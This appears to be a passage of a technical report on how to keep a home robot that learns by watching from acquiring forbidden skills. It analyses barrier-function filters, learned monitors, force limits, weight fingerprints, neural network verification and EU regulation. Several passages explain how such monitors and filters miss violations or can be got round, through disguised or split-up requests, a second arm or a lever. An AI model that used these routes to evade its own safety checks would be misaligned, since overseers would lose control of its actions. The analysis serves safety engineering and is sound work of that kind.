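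Screening also works much better on files than on a live view. It can keep the pill routine out of storage but can't easily hide it from the policy, which needs its camera images to move around the kitchen. Blanking the picture whenever somebody touches a medicine bottle could be dangerous. The robot in *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) uses one head-mounted camera both to watch people and to check its own movements for safety. If the developer blanked that camera, the robot would lose sight of the woman's hands while she was standing next to it.

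Deleting footage limits how long the robot keeps what it has learned. If the robot erases each day's footage at midnight and the woman takes her pill at eight in the morning, it still has a recording of the bottle for 16 hours a day, because it makes a new one each morning. The developer must also delete anything the system has derived from the footage, such as the fast weights in *WAM-TTT*, and any copies on other robots.

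A developer could avoid most of these problems by giving the policy only the current images and storing none of them. But then the owner couldn't teach the robot by showing it a task in person, and they may have bought it for that purpose. Nobody appears to have published an experiment measuring how well permissions or deletion keep a robot from learning a forbidden skill.

### A rule about distance and speed

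A safety filter leaves the policy free to learn and checks its movements instead. The best-understood filters use a control barrier function. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, define safety as never leaving a given set of states. The developer chooses a function h that is positive inside this set and zero at its edge, and the filter allows only movements for which

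dh/dt ≥ −α h,

where α is a positive constant. The closer the robot gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach.

Suppose the medicine bottle is in a closed cabinet and the robot's hand must stay out. Let h be the distance d between the hand and the cabinet, and let α be 2 per second. The hand may then approach no faster than 2d:

| Distance to the cabinet | Highest approach speed | Earliest arrival from 0.30 m |
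|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.60 m/s | at the start |
| 0.15 m | 0.30 m/s | 0.35 s |
| 0.05 m | 0.10 m/s | 0.90 s |
| 0.01 m | 0.02 m/s | 1.70 s |

Even if the policy always moves as fast as the rule permits, the distance after t seconds is

d(t) = 0.30 e^(−2t),

which never reaches zero. The hand therefore never enters the cabinet, and nothing in this argument depends on the policy. The robot could have watched a thousand people reach into the cabinet, or trained on the task all night, and the result would be the same.

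The filter should also interfere as little as possible. Let u be the movement that the robot carries out and u_policy the one that the policy proposed. At each step, the filter picks the u that minimises

‖u − u_policy‖²

among all those that satisfy the rule. If the hand is 5 cm from the cabinet and the policy proposes to move towards it at 0.5 m/s, the filter reduces that speed to 0.1 m/s and leaves any sideways movement unchanged. If the policy proposes to move away, the filter does nothing.

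### What the rule assumes

The argument depends on the filter having the correct distance, d. If the sensors overestimate d by 2 cm, the filter will allow an approach speed of 0.04 m/s when the hand is touching the door. The developer can subtract the largest expected error from d, but this makes the robot stop farther from everything it has to avoid.

The filter also has to check often enough. A hand at distance d from the cabinet is allowed to move at 2d per second, and if it kept moving at that speed, it would reach the cabinet in half a second. A filter that checked only at the start of each chunk of movements could therefore fail if a chunk lasted longer than half a second. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, avoid this by checking at the same rate as the robot's controller, which also lets the filter respond when something enters the workspace. They also assume that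 the perception system never underestimates the size of an obstacle and that the motors follow the commanded speeds closely enough.

In practice, perception is the weakest part. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a filter based on a barrier function to π0.5. They proved that the robot's hand would not hit the obstacle, provided that the system identified the obstacle correctly and enclosed all of it in a simple geometric shape. In simulation, the filter raised the share of collision-free runs from 17.1% to 68.9%, and from 18.7% to 77.9% when the hand could move but not rotate. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, in which the system picked the wrong obstacle, misjudged its position or underestimated its size. The filter protected only the hand, so other parts of the arm could still hit things.

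Wilkinson and colleagues extended the protection to the whole arm and to any object in the gripper. Otherwise, a robot could keep its hand out of the cabinet but still reach inside with a long spoon. On the same benchmark, their filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, though about one run in eleven still ended in a collision.

These filters can make a robot better at its tasks. The one that Hu and colleagues built raised task success from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because fewer knocked-over objects got in the robot's way. But it also sometimes pushed the arm into positions rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high above the table, where the policy behaved erratically. Developers should therefore test the policy and the filter together.

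### The bottle on the counter

Now suppose the woman leaves the bottle on the counter. The robot's hand is more than a metre from the cabinet, so the rule permits almost any movement, including gripping the bottle, pressing down on the cap and twisting it off. The proof about the cabinet remains correct, but it doesn't cover the bottle, which is what the restriction is about.

The developer could let d be the distance to the bottle instead. The robot would then never touch a medicine bottle, as long as it recognised every one. But it also couldn't clear the counter, put the bottle back in the cabinet or bring it to the woman unopened.

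Robots that handle objects need exceptions to any rule about distance. Wilkinson and colleagues note that an object the robot is about to pick up starts out in contact with its surroundings, which their rule counts as unsafe. In *VLSA*, a vision-language model selects the one obstacle that matters most, based on the instruction and the scene. If the instruction were to open the medicine bottle, the model would presumably select something else, such as a glass next to it. The filter would protect the glass and let the robot open the bottle.

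### Rules that depend on what an object is

Other filters account for what the objects are. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, used a language model to identify dangerous combinations of a held object and its surroundings, such as a cup of water above a laptop. Software turned each combination into a region that the robot's hand must avoid, and a barrier function enforced it. With this filter, a person steered the robot through 40 trajectories without a violation. With a filter that considered only collisions, a robot carrying water near some books was in violation 65% of the time. In a real kitchen, the new filter also stopped learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised can on a stove.

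The absence of violations shows that the filter enforced its rules, but not that the rules were right. Brunke and colleagues tested the rules separately against a set of just over 50 known constraints. When they asked the language model about one pair of objects at a time, it found 99% of the constraints, but only 60% of those it proposed were correct. When they asked for all the constraints at once, it found 78%, and only 29% of its proposals were correct. They had adjusted their prompt until the results were accurate enough on a validation set, so the model may miss more in an unfamiliar home.

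Their rules concern where the hand is, how fast it approaches and how far it tilts. None describes a cap coming off a bottle. The closest is the limit on rotation, which keeps a cup of water upright, but it penalises rotation rather than forbidding it. It reduced the median rotation speed by 75%, and a robot that twisted a cap at a quarter of the usual speed would still get it off.

Residents can also state rules. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a wheeled robot that a person can tell not to drive over an expensive rug. A vision-language model finds the rug in the camera image, and the robot recalculates its safety controller while running. The same approach could keep a robot away from the kitchen counter, but the limit would only cover where it goes, so the robot could still open a bottle left on the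 sofa.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a filter that takes its rule in words, such as "avoid the wine bottle". A learned component estimates whether a proposed movement will lead to a violation. If so, the filter substitutes the most similar movement that it rates as safe. In one simulated task, the robot had to place a block without hitting certain objects. The filter reduced collisions from 76% to 46% of runs, but success at the task fell from 100% to 40%. When the researchers gave the filter the exact position of every object, success rose to 60% but the collision rate stayed at 46%, so better cameras alone would not have reduced collisions. The filter also covers only rules about avoiding or approaching objects, which excludes a rule such as "don't open the bottle".

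Checking a robot's instructions is easier than checking its movements, but Karne and Balaji (2026) found in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* that filters that read only the instruction usually miss a harmful purpose when it is implied rather than stated.

### How many attempts a monitor misses

A learned monitor could watch the robot and stop it whenever it starts to open a medicine bottle. Suppose the monitor misses only 1% of attempts, and robots in 10,000 homes each make one attempt a day. The number that get through is

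10,000 × 0.01 = 100 a day,

or 36,500 a year. Some of these attempts would fail anyway. If the robots succeeded as often as HOST did on its new tasks, they would open about 62 bottles a day.

Current models may miss far more than 1%. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models on 500 images, half of which showed that a robot had disturbed an object it was supposed to avoid. The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of the violations. At that rate, the monitor would miss 4,360 attempts a day across the 10,000 homes. Another model detected 85.6% but also flagged 64.4% of the harmless images, and several models classified nearly everything as harmless. The comparison did not include GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may do better. Monitoring medicine bottles would also be easier in one respect, because the monitor could look for one specific event.

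False alarms would also be a problem. Gemini wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless images. If each robot took 50 harmless actions a day and the monitor judged each one once, it would wrongly interrupt 24,000 actions a day across the 10,000 homes. Owners would probably ignore the monitor or ask for a way to switch it off.

A second monitor with a 1% miss rate would reduce missed attempts from 100 a day to one if the two made mistakes independently. Two monitors that use the same camera would not be independent, since both would miss the bottle when the gripper hides it. A monitor that measures force at the wrist would work better alongside one that uses images.

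Many existing monitors are built for a different problem, detecting when a robot is about to fail. Those in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) detect erratic movements and a lack of progress in the task. A robot that had learned to open the bottle well would move smoothly and make steady progress, so it would not trigger such a monitor.

### Checks on a robot that is still learning

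*SafeMimic* applies its checks while the robot learns from a video of a person. Bahety and colleagues used a wheeled robot with an arm and gave it one video of each of seven tasks, such as filling a pot or loading an oven. Their software divides the video into steps that each make one change, such as opening the oven door. For every step, the robot tries movements close to the person's. Before each movement, six learned predictors each estimate the risk of a different failure: hitting something with the arm, hitting something with the base, reaching a joint's limit, using too much force, losing its grip, or dropping an object. The software takes the highest of the six estimates as the movement's risk.

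If none of the candidate movements is safe enough, the robot reverses its last movement and tries again from there. If it is still stuck after 50 movements, it goes back further and grips the object differently. A step that involved handling an object took about 15 minutes on average. The robot completed at least 40% of its attempts at every task, whereas a robot that only copied the person's movements never completed any.

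A person watched the robot and counted its unsafe actions. With the predictors, 0.6% of actions were unsafe, compared with 14.2% when the robot explored without them. Even at the lower rate, a robot that takes 50 actions has a 26% chance of taking at least one unsafe action, if the risks are independent.

The researchers chose the six types of failure in advance, and doing a forbidden task is not among them. If this robot watched the woman take her pill, it would look for a way to press and twist the cap without dropping the bottle or straining its wrist. Once it found one, it could store it for next time. The checks would make the robot learn more carefully, and possibly more successfully.

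A developer could add a seventh predictor for a cap coming off a medicine bottle. Bahety and colleagues trained theirs in simulation, so this one would need simulated childproof bottles that behave realistically. It would also have to be right the first time, because reversing a movement can close a drawer the robot has just opened but can't put spilled tablets back in the bottle.

Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, take a different approach and keep the robot in situations that its demonstrations cover. Their method scores each position of the gripper by how well the camera there can see the goal and how familiar the view is. The familiarity score is

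exp(−D²/2),

where D measures how much the view differs from those in the demonstrations. It falls from 0.61 at D = 1 to 0.01 at D = 3. When the gripper is about to leave the region with acceptable scores, a recovery controller steers it back and changes the policy's movement as little as possible.

On a real robot that sorted sweets, this raised one policy's success rate from 62% to about 86%. When the researchers changed the starting position, disturbed the robot during the task and added unfamiliar objects, it raised the rate from 42% to 84%. In this work, "safe" means that the policy can succeed at its task as often as it ever does, regardless of whether the task is harmful.

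The main problem with using the method as a restriction is that the demonstrations define the permitted region. If the robot adds a video of the pill routine to its demonstrations and the developer's software recalculates the region, opening the bottle becomes permitted. To prevent this, the developer would have to calculate the region once, from approved demonstrations only, and the robot could then learn much less from its owner. The robot would have to stay close to what those demonstrations show, but even if they contained no medicine bottles, a bottle on the counter wouldn't necessarily stop it from working, as the tests with unfamiliar objects show.

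### Limits on force, speed and tools

A robot that physically can't press hard enough won't open a childproof cap, however many people it has watched do it. Suppose the cap needs a downward push of 30 newtons, roughly the weight of a three-litre bottle of water, and a clutch in the robot's arm slips at 20 newtons. One arm pressing directly on the cap will always fail. The clutch works without a camera, and updating the policy won't change the force at which it slips.

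A robot whose arms are each limited to 20 newtons could still open a bottle whose cap needs a 30-newton push. It could push with both arms, or with one arm and a lever that doubles the force. Resting a heavy pan on the cap might also help a single arm push hard enough. A robot that pursues the goal of opening the bottle might find one of these methods, or it might break the bottle.

The limit would also apply to every other task, so the robot might be unable to scrub a burnt pan, push a plug into a socket or press the lid onto a lunch box. The developer could instead have the controller limit force only when the gripper holds a medicine bottle. Bahety and colleagues used a force sensor in the robot's wrist to detect excessive force, and the controller could use a similar sensor. This narrower limit would keep the robot useful, but it would again depend on recognising the bottle, and anyone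 able to change the controller's software could remove it.

Speed limits do little to stop a robot from opening a bottle, since pressing and twisting the cap also works when done slowly. They mainly reduce the harm from a collision. The kinetic energy of a moving arm is ½mv², so reducing its speed from 0.6 to 0.1 m/s cuts the energy to one thirty-sixth. Speed limits also give people more time to step in. A robot that normally opens a bottle in five seconds would need 30 seconds at a sixth of the speed. But every other movement would slow down too, and an owner who has to wait six minutes for a one-minute job will want the limit raised.

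The choice of gripper can also rule out some tasks. Fingers that can't close to less than 5 cm apart could hold a wide jam lid but not a spoon or the cap of a small medicine bottle. An owner can sometimes remove a hardware limit by buying a new part, such as the continuously turning gripper that GPT-6 Astra lacked when it failed to unscrew a bottle cap. A developer who relies on the hardware would therefore have to control which grippers and tools the robot accepts, including tools already in the home, such as a rubber pad or bottle opener.

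Locking a medicine cabinet restricts a robot's access to it without making the robot's hands less useful. But the type of lock matters when the robot can learn by watching. If someone opens a combination lock in front of the robot's camera every morning, they demonstrate the code along with the rest of their routine. A key that they carry would be safer.

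## Whether a restriction can be verified

Parents and regulators will want some assurance that the developer's chosen limit works. The developer may tell them that engineers have verified the robot, which can mean at least four things. The engineers may have confirmed that the robot's weights are unchanged since approval, tested samples of its behaviour, tried to prove a property of the policy, or tried to prove a property of a filter around it.

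These activities give a household different assurances. Unchanged weights show that nobody has retrained the policy. Tests estimate how often the robot opens a medicine bottle in conditions like those tested. A proof about the policy would show that it never chooses movements that open the bottle, for any input in an exactly defined set. A proof about a filter shows that the robot's movements obey a rule, such as staying out of the medicine cabinet, whatever movements the policy outputs.

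### Fingerprints of the weights

An engineer can check whether a robot's weights have changed by computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file. A policy with three billion weights takes up about six gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a common method reduces this to a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing a single weight almost certainly changes the fingerprint, because the chance that a different file produces the same one by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

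A matching fingerprint shows that θₛ = θ₀, but the restriction also depends on the context cₛ, which the fingerprint doesn't cover. HOST learns new tasks with frozen weights, so its fingerprint would be the same before and after it learned to open a medicine bottle.

A changed fingerprint is hard to interpret too. An evening of training on towels would change it completely, whether or not the training affected what the robot does with bottles.

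The developer could extend the check to the stored videos, the fast weights and the filter's software and settings, so that an inspector would notice a new video in the library. But a policy with a 30-second memory gets new context with every camera image, and nobody can approve those images in advance. A separate secure chip would be better than the robot's main computer for computing the fingerprint, because someone who has tampered with the main computer could make it report the old value.

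Tests measure what the robot does, so they can reveal skills that a fingerprint misses. But even if the robot fails hundreds of times in a row, that is weak evidence about what it could learn from a video nobody tried, so a proof would be very valuable.

### What a proof about the policy would have to cover

The restriction has to hold after everything the robot may see in use. Agia describes the variability that learned policies meet there as open-ended, and even a crude count of what a robot might do gives very large numbers. If it has 30 motion primitives and a task takes five steps, there are

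30⁵ = 24,300,000

possible sequences. Trying each of them once, at two minutes per attempt, would take about 92 years. With ten steps, there are about 590 trillion sequences.

Although this rules out testing every sequence, a proof may still be possible, because one argument can cover any number of cases. Suppose the only forbidden pattern were a press followed directly by a twist. Of the 24.3 million sequences, 107,910 contain that pattern. A program that stores only the previous step could reject all of them, and it would be easy to prove that the program works.

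A program that checks for a press followed by a turn does not reliably detect a robot opening a medicine bottle. It would stop a robot that pressed a soap dispenser and then turned off the tap, but not one that levered the cap off a medicine bottle with a knife.

To prove that a robot will never do something, the developer must define that action exactly, using quantities the robot can measure or compute, such as pixel values, joint angles and forces. "Opens a medicine bottle" cannot be defined this way, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a medicine bottle and which show a bottle of vitamins. The developer could train a classifier and define a medicine bottle as anything the classifier labels as one, but if the classifier missed one medicine bottle in 50, the proof would not apply to that bottle.

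The word "opens" is no easier to define. The cap may be loose but still resting on the bottle, or the robot may have pressed down on the cap while a child twisted it. People can decide whether these cases count as opening, but somebody then has to express each decision in terms of sensor data.

Whether an action is unsafe also depends on facts that the sensors may not detect. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a robot spilling liquid as it carries it, which is a serious danger in an older person's home but may matter less in a factory. Similarly, a resident with arthritis and a family with small children need opposite rules for the same bottle.

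### Filtering by meaning

A similar problem arises in language models when developers want to block text because of what it means. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that such filtering has limits that better machine learning cannot remove.

Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is permissible, unless all behaviours are permissible or none are. For example, a general-purpose model might direct a robot by writing short programs. One of these could search for a number with some property and open the medicine bottle if it finds one. If mathematicians don't know whether such a number exists, they don't know whether the program would ever open the bottle.

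Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not technically apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle inputs of limited length, so they give a second argument for outputs of limited length. A user can ask a language model to disguise its answer, for instance by shifting every letter three places in the alphabet, and then reverse the disguise. The filter has no access to the user's choice of disguise, and any harmless-looking text could be a forbidden text under some disguise. A filter that had to block every disguised version of a forbidden text would therefore have to block everything. The argument assumes that the model can apply any such disguise correctly, which the researchers note may not be true of existing models.

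This second argument is much weaker for a robot's movements. A person can decode scrambled instructions, but to open a childproof cap, the robot has to push and twist with the right force, and a sensor in its wrist can measure that force. The argument is more relevant to filters that screen instructions, because a resident could tell the robot that "the jam" now means the white bottle by the sink and then ask it to open the jam.

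Glukhov and colleagues also show that a user can combine harmless parts into a forbidden whole, which they call a mosaic prompt. Each function of ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, has innocent uses. Someone who wants ransomware can ask for each function in a separate conversation and then assemble them.

A resident could split up the task of opening a medicine bottle in the same way, asking the robot to hold the bottle, then press on the cap, then turn its wrist. A filter that judged each request separately might allow all three. A filter that kept a record of her requests could detect the combination, but not if she gave some of the steps to another robot or did them herself. The robot might even combine the steps itself, since GEN-1.5 has already joined two separate demonstrations into one task.

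The researchers conclude that developers should treat filtering as a security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring. They also note that a model restricted to a list of approved outputs would produce nothing unexpected, but would be much less useful. For a robot, the equivalent would be a list of approved movements or whole tasks.

### How large a network the tools can check

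Because a robot's computer is finite, Rice's theorem does not prevent a developer from verifying the robot's policy. A program could in principle do so by checking the policy's output for every input it might receive, but in practice there are too many inputs. A single colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and if each can take 256 levels, the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits.

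Verification tools avoid going through the inputs one by one. They calculate how far the output could move when the input varies within a given range. Consider a toy policy that turns one sensor reading x into a downward push

y = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x).

The developer wants to prove that y stays below 0.3 whenever x is between 0.4 and 0.6. Over that range, each of the two terms in y is between 0 and 0.2, so adding their upper limits gives an upper bound of 0.4, which is too high to prove the claim.

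However, the two terms are never both above zero, and the tool can use this by splitting the range at x = 0.5. The first term is zero in the lower half and the second is zero in the upper half, so y is at most 0.2 in both halves. The tool has then proved the claim for every reading in the range without testing any of them.

Each term in this example acts like a neuron that is either on or off. A network with 50 neurons that could be in either state might require checking up to 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a thousand trillion. Good tools calculate tighter limits and need far fewer cases, but the worst case still doubles with each additional neuron that could be in either state.

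*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports how seven current tools ranked on 25 sets of problems, with a total time limit of six hours per set. A correct answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost 150, because a false proof is worse than no proof. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines tight limits with splitting. Its developers report that a new technique cut the running time by more than half on one class of problems. In the worst case, a speedup of that size lets the tool handle only one or two more undecided neurons in the same time.

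The networks in the problem sets varied widely in size. Each network in ACAS Xu, a set designed for avoiding aircraft collisions, has only 300 hidden neurons. VGG-16, an image classifier, has about 138 million weights, but fewer than half of the participants voted to include it in the main track. Tools also don't necessarily solve the problem sets they attempt. A robot policy with seven billion weights is about 50 times as large as VGG-16. Kaulen and colleagues call neural network verification an open problem.

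Even a tool that could handle such a large policy would prove much less than the household needs. These tools typically start with one image and try to prove that the network's answer stays the same if every pixel changes slightly. For the home robot, a tool might start with one photograph of the medicine bottle and prove that the next few movements do not press on the cap. The proof would probably not cover a photograph from a slightly different angle, because turning the bottle a few degrees can change many pixels a lot.

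The robot also acts in a loop, in which each movement changes what the camera sees next. Some tools can handle such loops. CORA, which came fourth, can analyse whether a network controlling a car keeps a safe distance for a set time, but this requires a mathematical model of how the car responds to its controls. Analysing the home robot would require a model of how the kitchen, the bottle and the camera images respond to its movements. Ahmed and colleagues note that it is hard to build a reliable model of a robot and its surroundings from the small amount of noisy data available outside the laboratory.

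Learning adds a third difficulty. If the policy follows videos, the proof has to cover every video it might receive, as well as every view of the kitchen. If the policy updates its weights, the proof applies only to the old version, so a robot trained with TIDE would need a new proof every few minutes.

NNV, another tool in the competition, can use conformal prediction, which scales better. This method takes a sample of cases and calculates limits that new cases will rarely exceed. Kaulen and colleagues note that its guarantees are only probabilistic. Its basic form also assumes that the new cases resemble the sample, as they would if both came from the same source. A video that teaches the robot an unfamiliar task could break this assumption.

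### Proving that a filter works

Proving that a filter works is much easier because its rule can involve only a few measured quantities. The earlier medicine cabinet rule used a single distance. The method by Ahmed and colleagues describes the gripper with seven numbers, three for position and four for orientation, while one small image contains 150,528 values.

Their proof rests on a condition that the mathematician Nagumo published in 1942. With h again falling to zero at the edge of the permitted region, the robot stays inside as long as

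dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0.

A robot at the edge of the region may move inwards or along the edge, but not out. The proof therefore has to cover only the edge, and it holds whatever the policy learns, as long as learning never changes the filter.

This kind of proof assumes more than the accurate sensors and frequent checks that the cabinet rule needed. Ahmed and colleagues point out that most such methods require a known model of how the robot responds to commands. A filter also needs at least one permitted action at every moment. The robot can always obey a rule about a cabinet by standing still, but that may not be enough with people, who can move toward it.

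Suppose the robot's hand is between the cabinet and the woman's hand, 10 cm from each, and the earlier rule applies to both, with α equal to 2 per second. If her hand approaches at 0.5 m/s, the rule allows the gap to close at only 0.2 m/s, so the robot has to retreat at 0.3 m/s or more. But it may approach the cabinet at no more than 0.2 m/s. Unless it can move sideways, no movement satisfies the rule for both. The developer then has to decide whether the filter should break the rule for the cabinet or for her hand, and the proof no longer covers both.

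For the bottle on the counter, the filter could, for example, stop the gripper from twisting whenever it presses down with more than 10 newtons. A developer could prove that a simple controller follows this rule if the force sensor is accurate and the motors stop quickly enough. The robot then could not twist open a childproof cap, provided that every such cap needs a push of more than 10 newtons.

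That last condition is about the bottles, so no proof about the robot can establish it. Somebody has to measure the caps, including old and worn ones. If one cap in 50 opens with a lighter push, the rule doesn't protect that bottle. As with any force limit, the robot might also get around the rule by using its other arm or putting a weight on the cap.

Restrictions therefore differ in how much of them a proof can cover:

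| Restriction | What the filter has to measure | What the developer still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| The hand stays out of the closed cabinet | The positions of the hand and the cabinet | The accuracy of the sensors and motors |
| The gripper never twists while pressing hard | Force and rotation at the wrist | The force sensor, and how hard people have to press on real caps |
| The robot never touches a medicine bottle | The position and identity of every bottle | How reliably the robot recognises medicine bottles |
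| The robot never opens a medicine bottle | Whether a bottle is about to open, by any method | Recognition, plus every method the rule leaves out |
| The robot never gives a child a tablet | The identity of the object and the person | How reliably it recognises both |

A mathematician could prove that any of these restrictions holds by assuming perfect recognition. For the restrictions in the last three rows, most of the difficulty is in recognition itself, so such a proof would add little to the tests of recognition.

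### The EU's rules for machines that keep learning

The European Union has begun to regulate machines whose behaviour changes after sale. Its Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and contains special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that are designed to work with varying levels of autonomy.

The regulation does not define this phrase, and Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that AI practitioners and lawyers have debated its meaning considerably. The phrase seems to fit a robot that retrains itself in the home. Whether it fits a robot like HOST, whose weights never change, is less clear. The words "behaviour or logic" suggest that it could, because a robot that learns a new task from a stored video has changed its behaviour even if its underlying model is the same.

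The Machinery Regulation might not apply to the home robot at all. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment, and a robot that does chores might count as one. The regulation could still apply to a similar robot built for a care home or a pharmacy.

For machines that it does cover, the most relevant rule is that the control system must not cause "actions beyond its defined task and movement space". The two parts of this limit require different evidence. The movement space is geometric, so a developer could enforce it with a filter and prove that the filter works, though the sensors would still need testing. The task space depends on what the robot is doing. A robot could open a medicine bottle without leaving its permitted movement space, so the developer would have to rely mostly on tests, unless a physical limit such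 as a maximum force also rules out the task.

Much also depends on how the manufacturer defines the task space. If it is "household tasks that the owner demonstrates", it may well include opening a medicine bottle. A list of approved tasks would exclude that, but it would also exclude every harmless task the manufacturer left off.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider what the machine might learn. Their risk assessment must cover foreseeable misuse, as well as hazards they can foresee at the time of sale from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. A developer who sells a robot that learns by watching people can foresee that it might watch someone take a pill. Tests with demonstrations and retraining would be the obvious evidence, since they measure what the robot could learn.

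Other duties are closer to checking software fingerprints. The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely, and collect evidence when somebody changes its software or configuration. A log of safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A developer could meet this duty by storing the filter's settings where the learning software cannot change them, and comparing their fingerprint with that of the approved settings.

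To keep a self-evolving machine safe, people must also be able to correct it at all times. For the home robot, this could mean stopping it, restoring the approved weights and deleting what it has stored. The developer would have to test that this works, and could then use fingerprints to confirm that the approved version is back.

The regulation is stricter about machine learning that performs a safety function. If a monitor is meant to stop dangerous movements and its behaviour evolves through machine learning, it falls into a category that requires an independent body to take part in the assessment. This category would not include a fixed filter or, apparently, a learned policy that only does chores. The developer therefore has a legal as well as a mathematical reason to use a filter that doesn't learn.

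### Changes that the developer planned in advance

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, deals more directly with systems that learn after sale. Its main requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include certain AI systems in regulated products. Before selling a high-risk system, a developer must put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

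Under *Article 43.4* of the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as a substantial modification if its provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's introductory text, adds that the original assessment must have covered those changes.

*Article 15* also requires developers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's possibly biased outputs influence its later inputs. A home robot trained with TIDE could create such a loop, because the system would discard correct refusals, leaving fewer to train on later. The developer could check for this by testing whether successive versions gradually stop refusing.

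Until this year, these provisions were due to apply to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Article 15 and the AI Act's rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. These requirements are to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation, points out that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

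Article 43 is not on the list of provisions that the Commission must carry over. Under the Machinery Regulation's own definition, a substantial modification is a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and that requires certain additional protective measures. A manufacturer that advertises a robot as able to learn from its owner has foreseen that it will learn. A newly learned skill might therefore not count as a substantial modification, and the original risk assessment would then have to cover it.

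The AI Act's own rules on learning still matter for high-risk systems outside machinery. A robot that helps people with arthritis open their medicine might count as a medical device. The high-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, and to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as some biometric systems, from 2 December 2027.

The table matches the main duties under both laws with the kind of verification that could help to meet them:

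| Duty | Verification that could help | What it would not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Identify safety software and record changes (Machinery Regulation) | Fingerprints of the software, weights and settings | What the robot has learned from its context |
| Stay within the defined movement space (Machinery Regulation) | A proof about the filter, with tests of its sensors | What the robot does inside that space |
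| Stay within the defined task space (Machinery Regulation) | Tests, and a proof where a physical limit rules out the task | What happens after an untried demonstration |
| Assess hazards from foreseeable learning (Machinery Regulation) | Tests with demonstrations, tools and retraining | Whether the testers found the most effective help |
| Limit feedback loops (AI Act) | Tests of successive versions | Changes too small for the tests to detect |
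| Determine changes in advance (AI Act) | Tests across the planned range, and proofs of any physical limits | What the robot can learn outside that range |

Changes will be especially hard to determine in advance for a robot that learns by watching, because the developer can specify how the robot learns but not what the residents will show it. The exemption in Article 43 covers changes to the system and its performance, so a plan that describes only the learning method may not be enough.

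A narrower plan would be easier to assess. The developer could let the robot learn only tasks on an approved list, and test it with several demonstrations of each. The developer would also have to check whether learning those tasks makes the robot better at opening medicine bottles, as training on stiff jam jars might. Adding even a harmless task to the list, such as folding napkins, could then require a new assessment.
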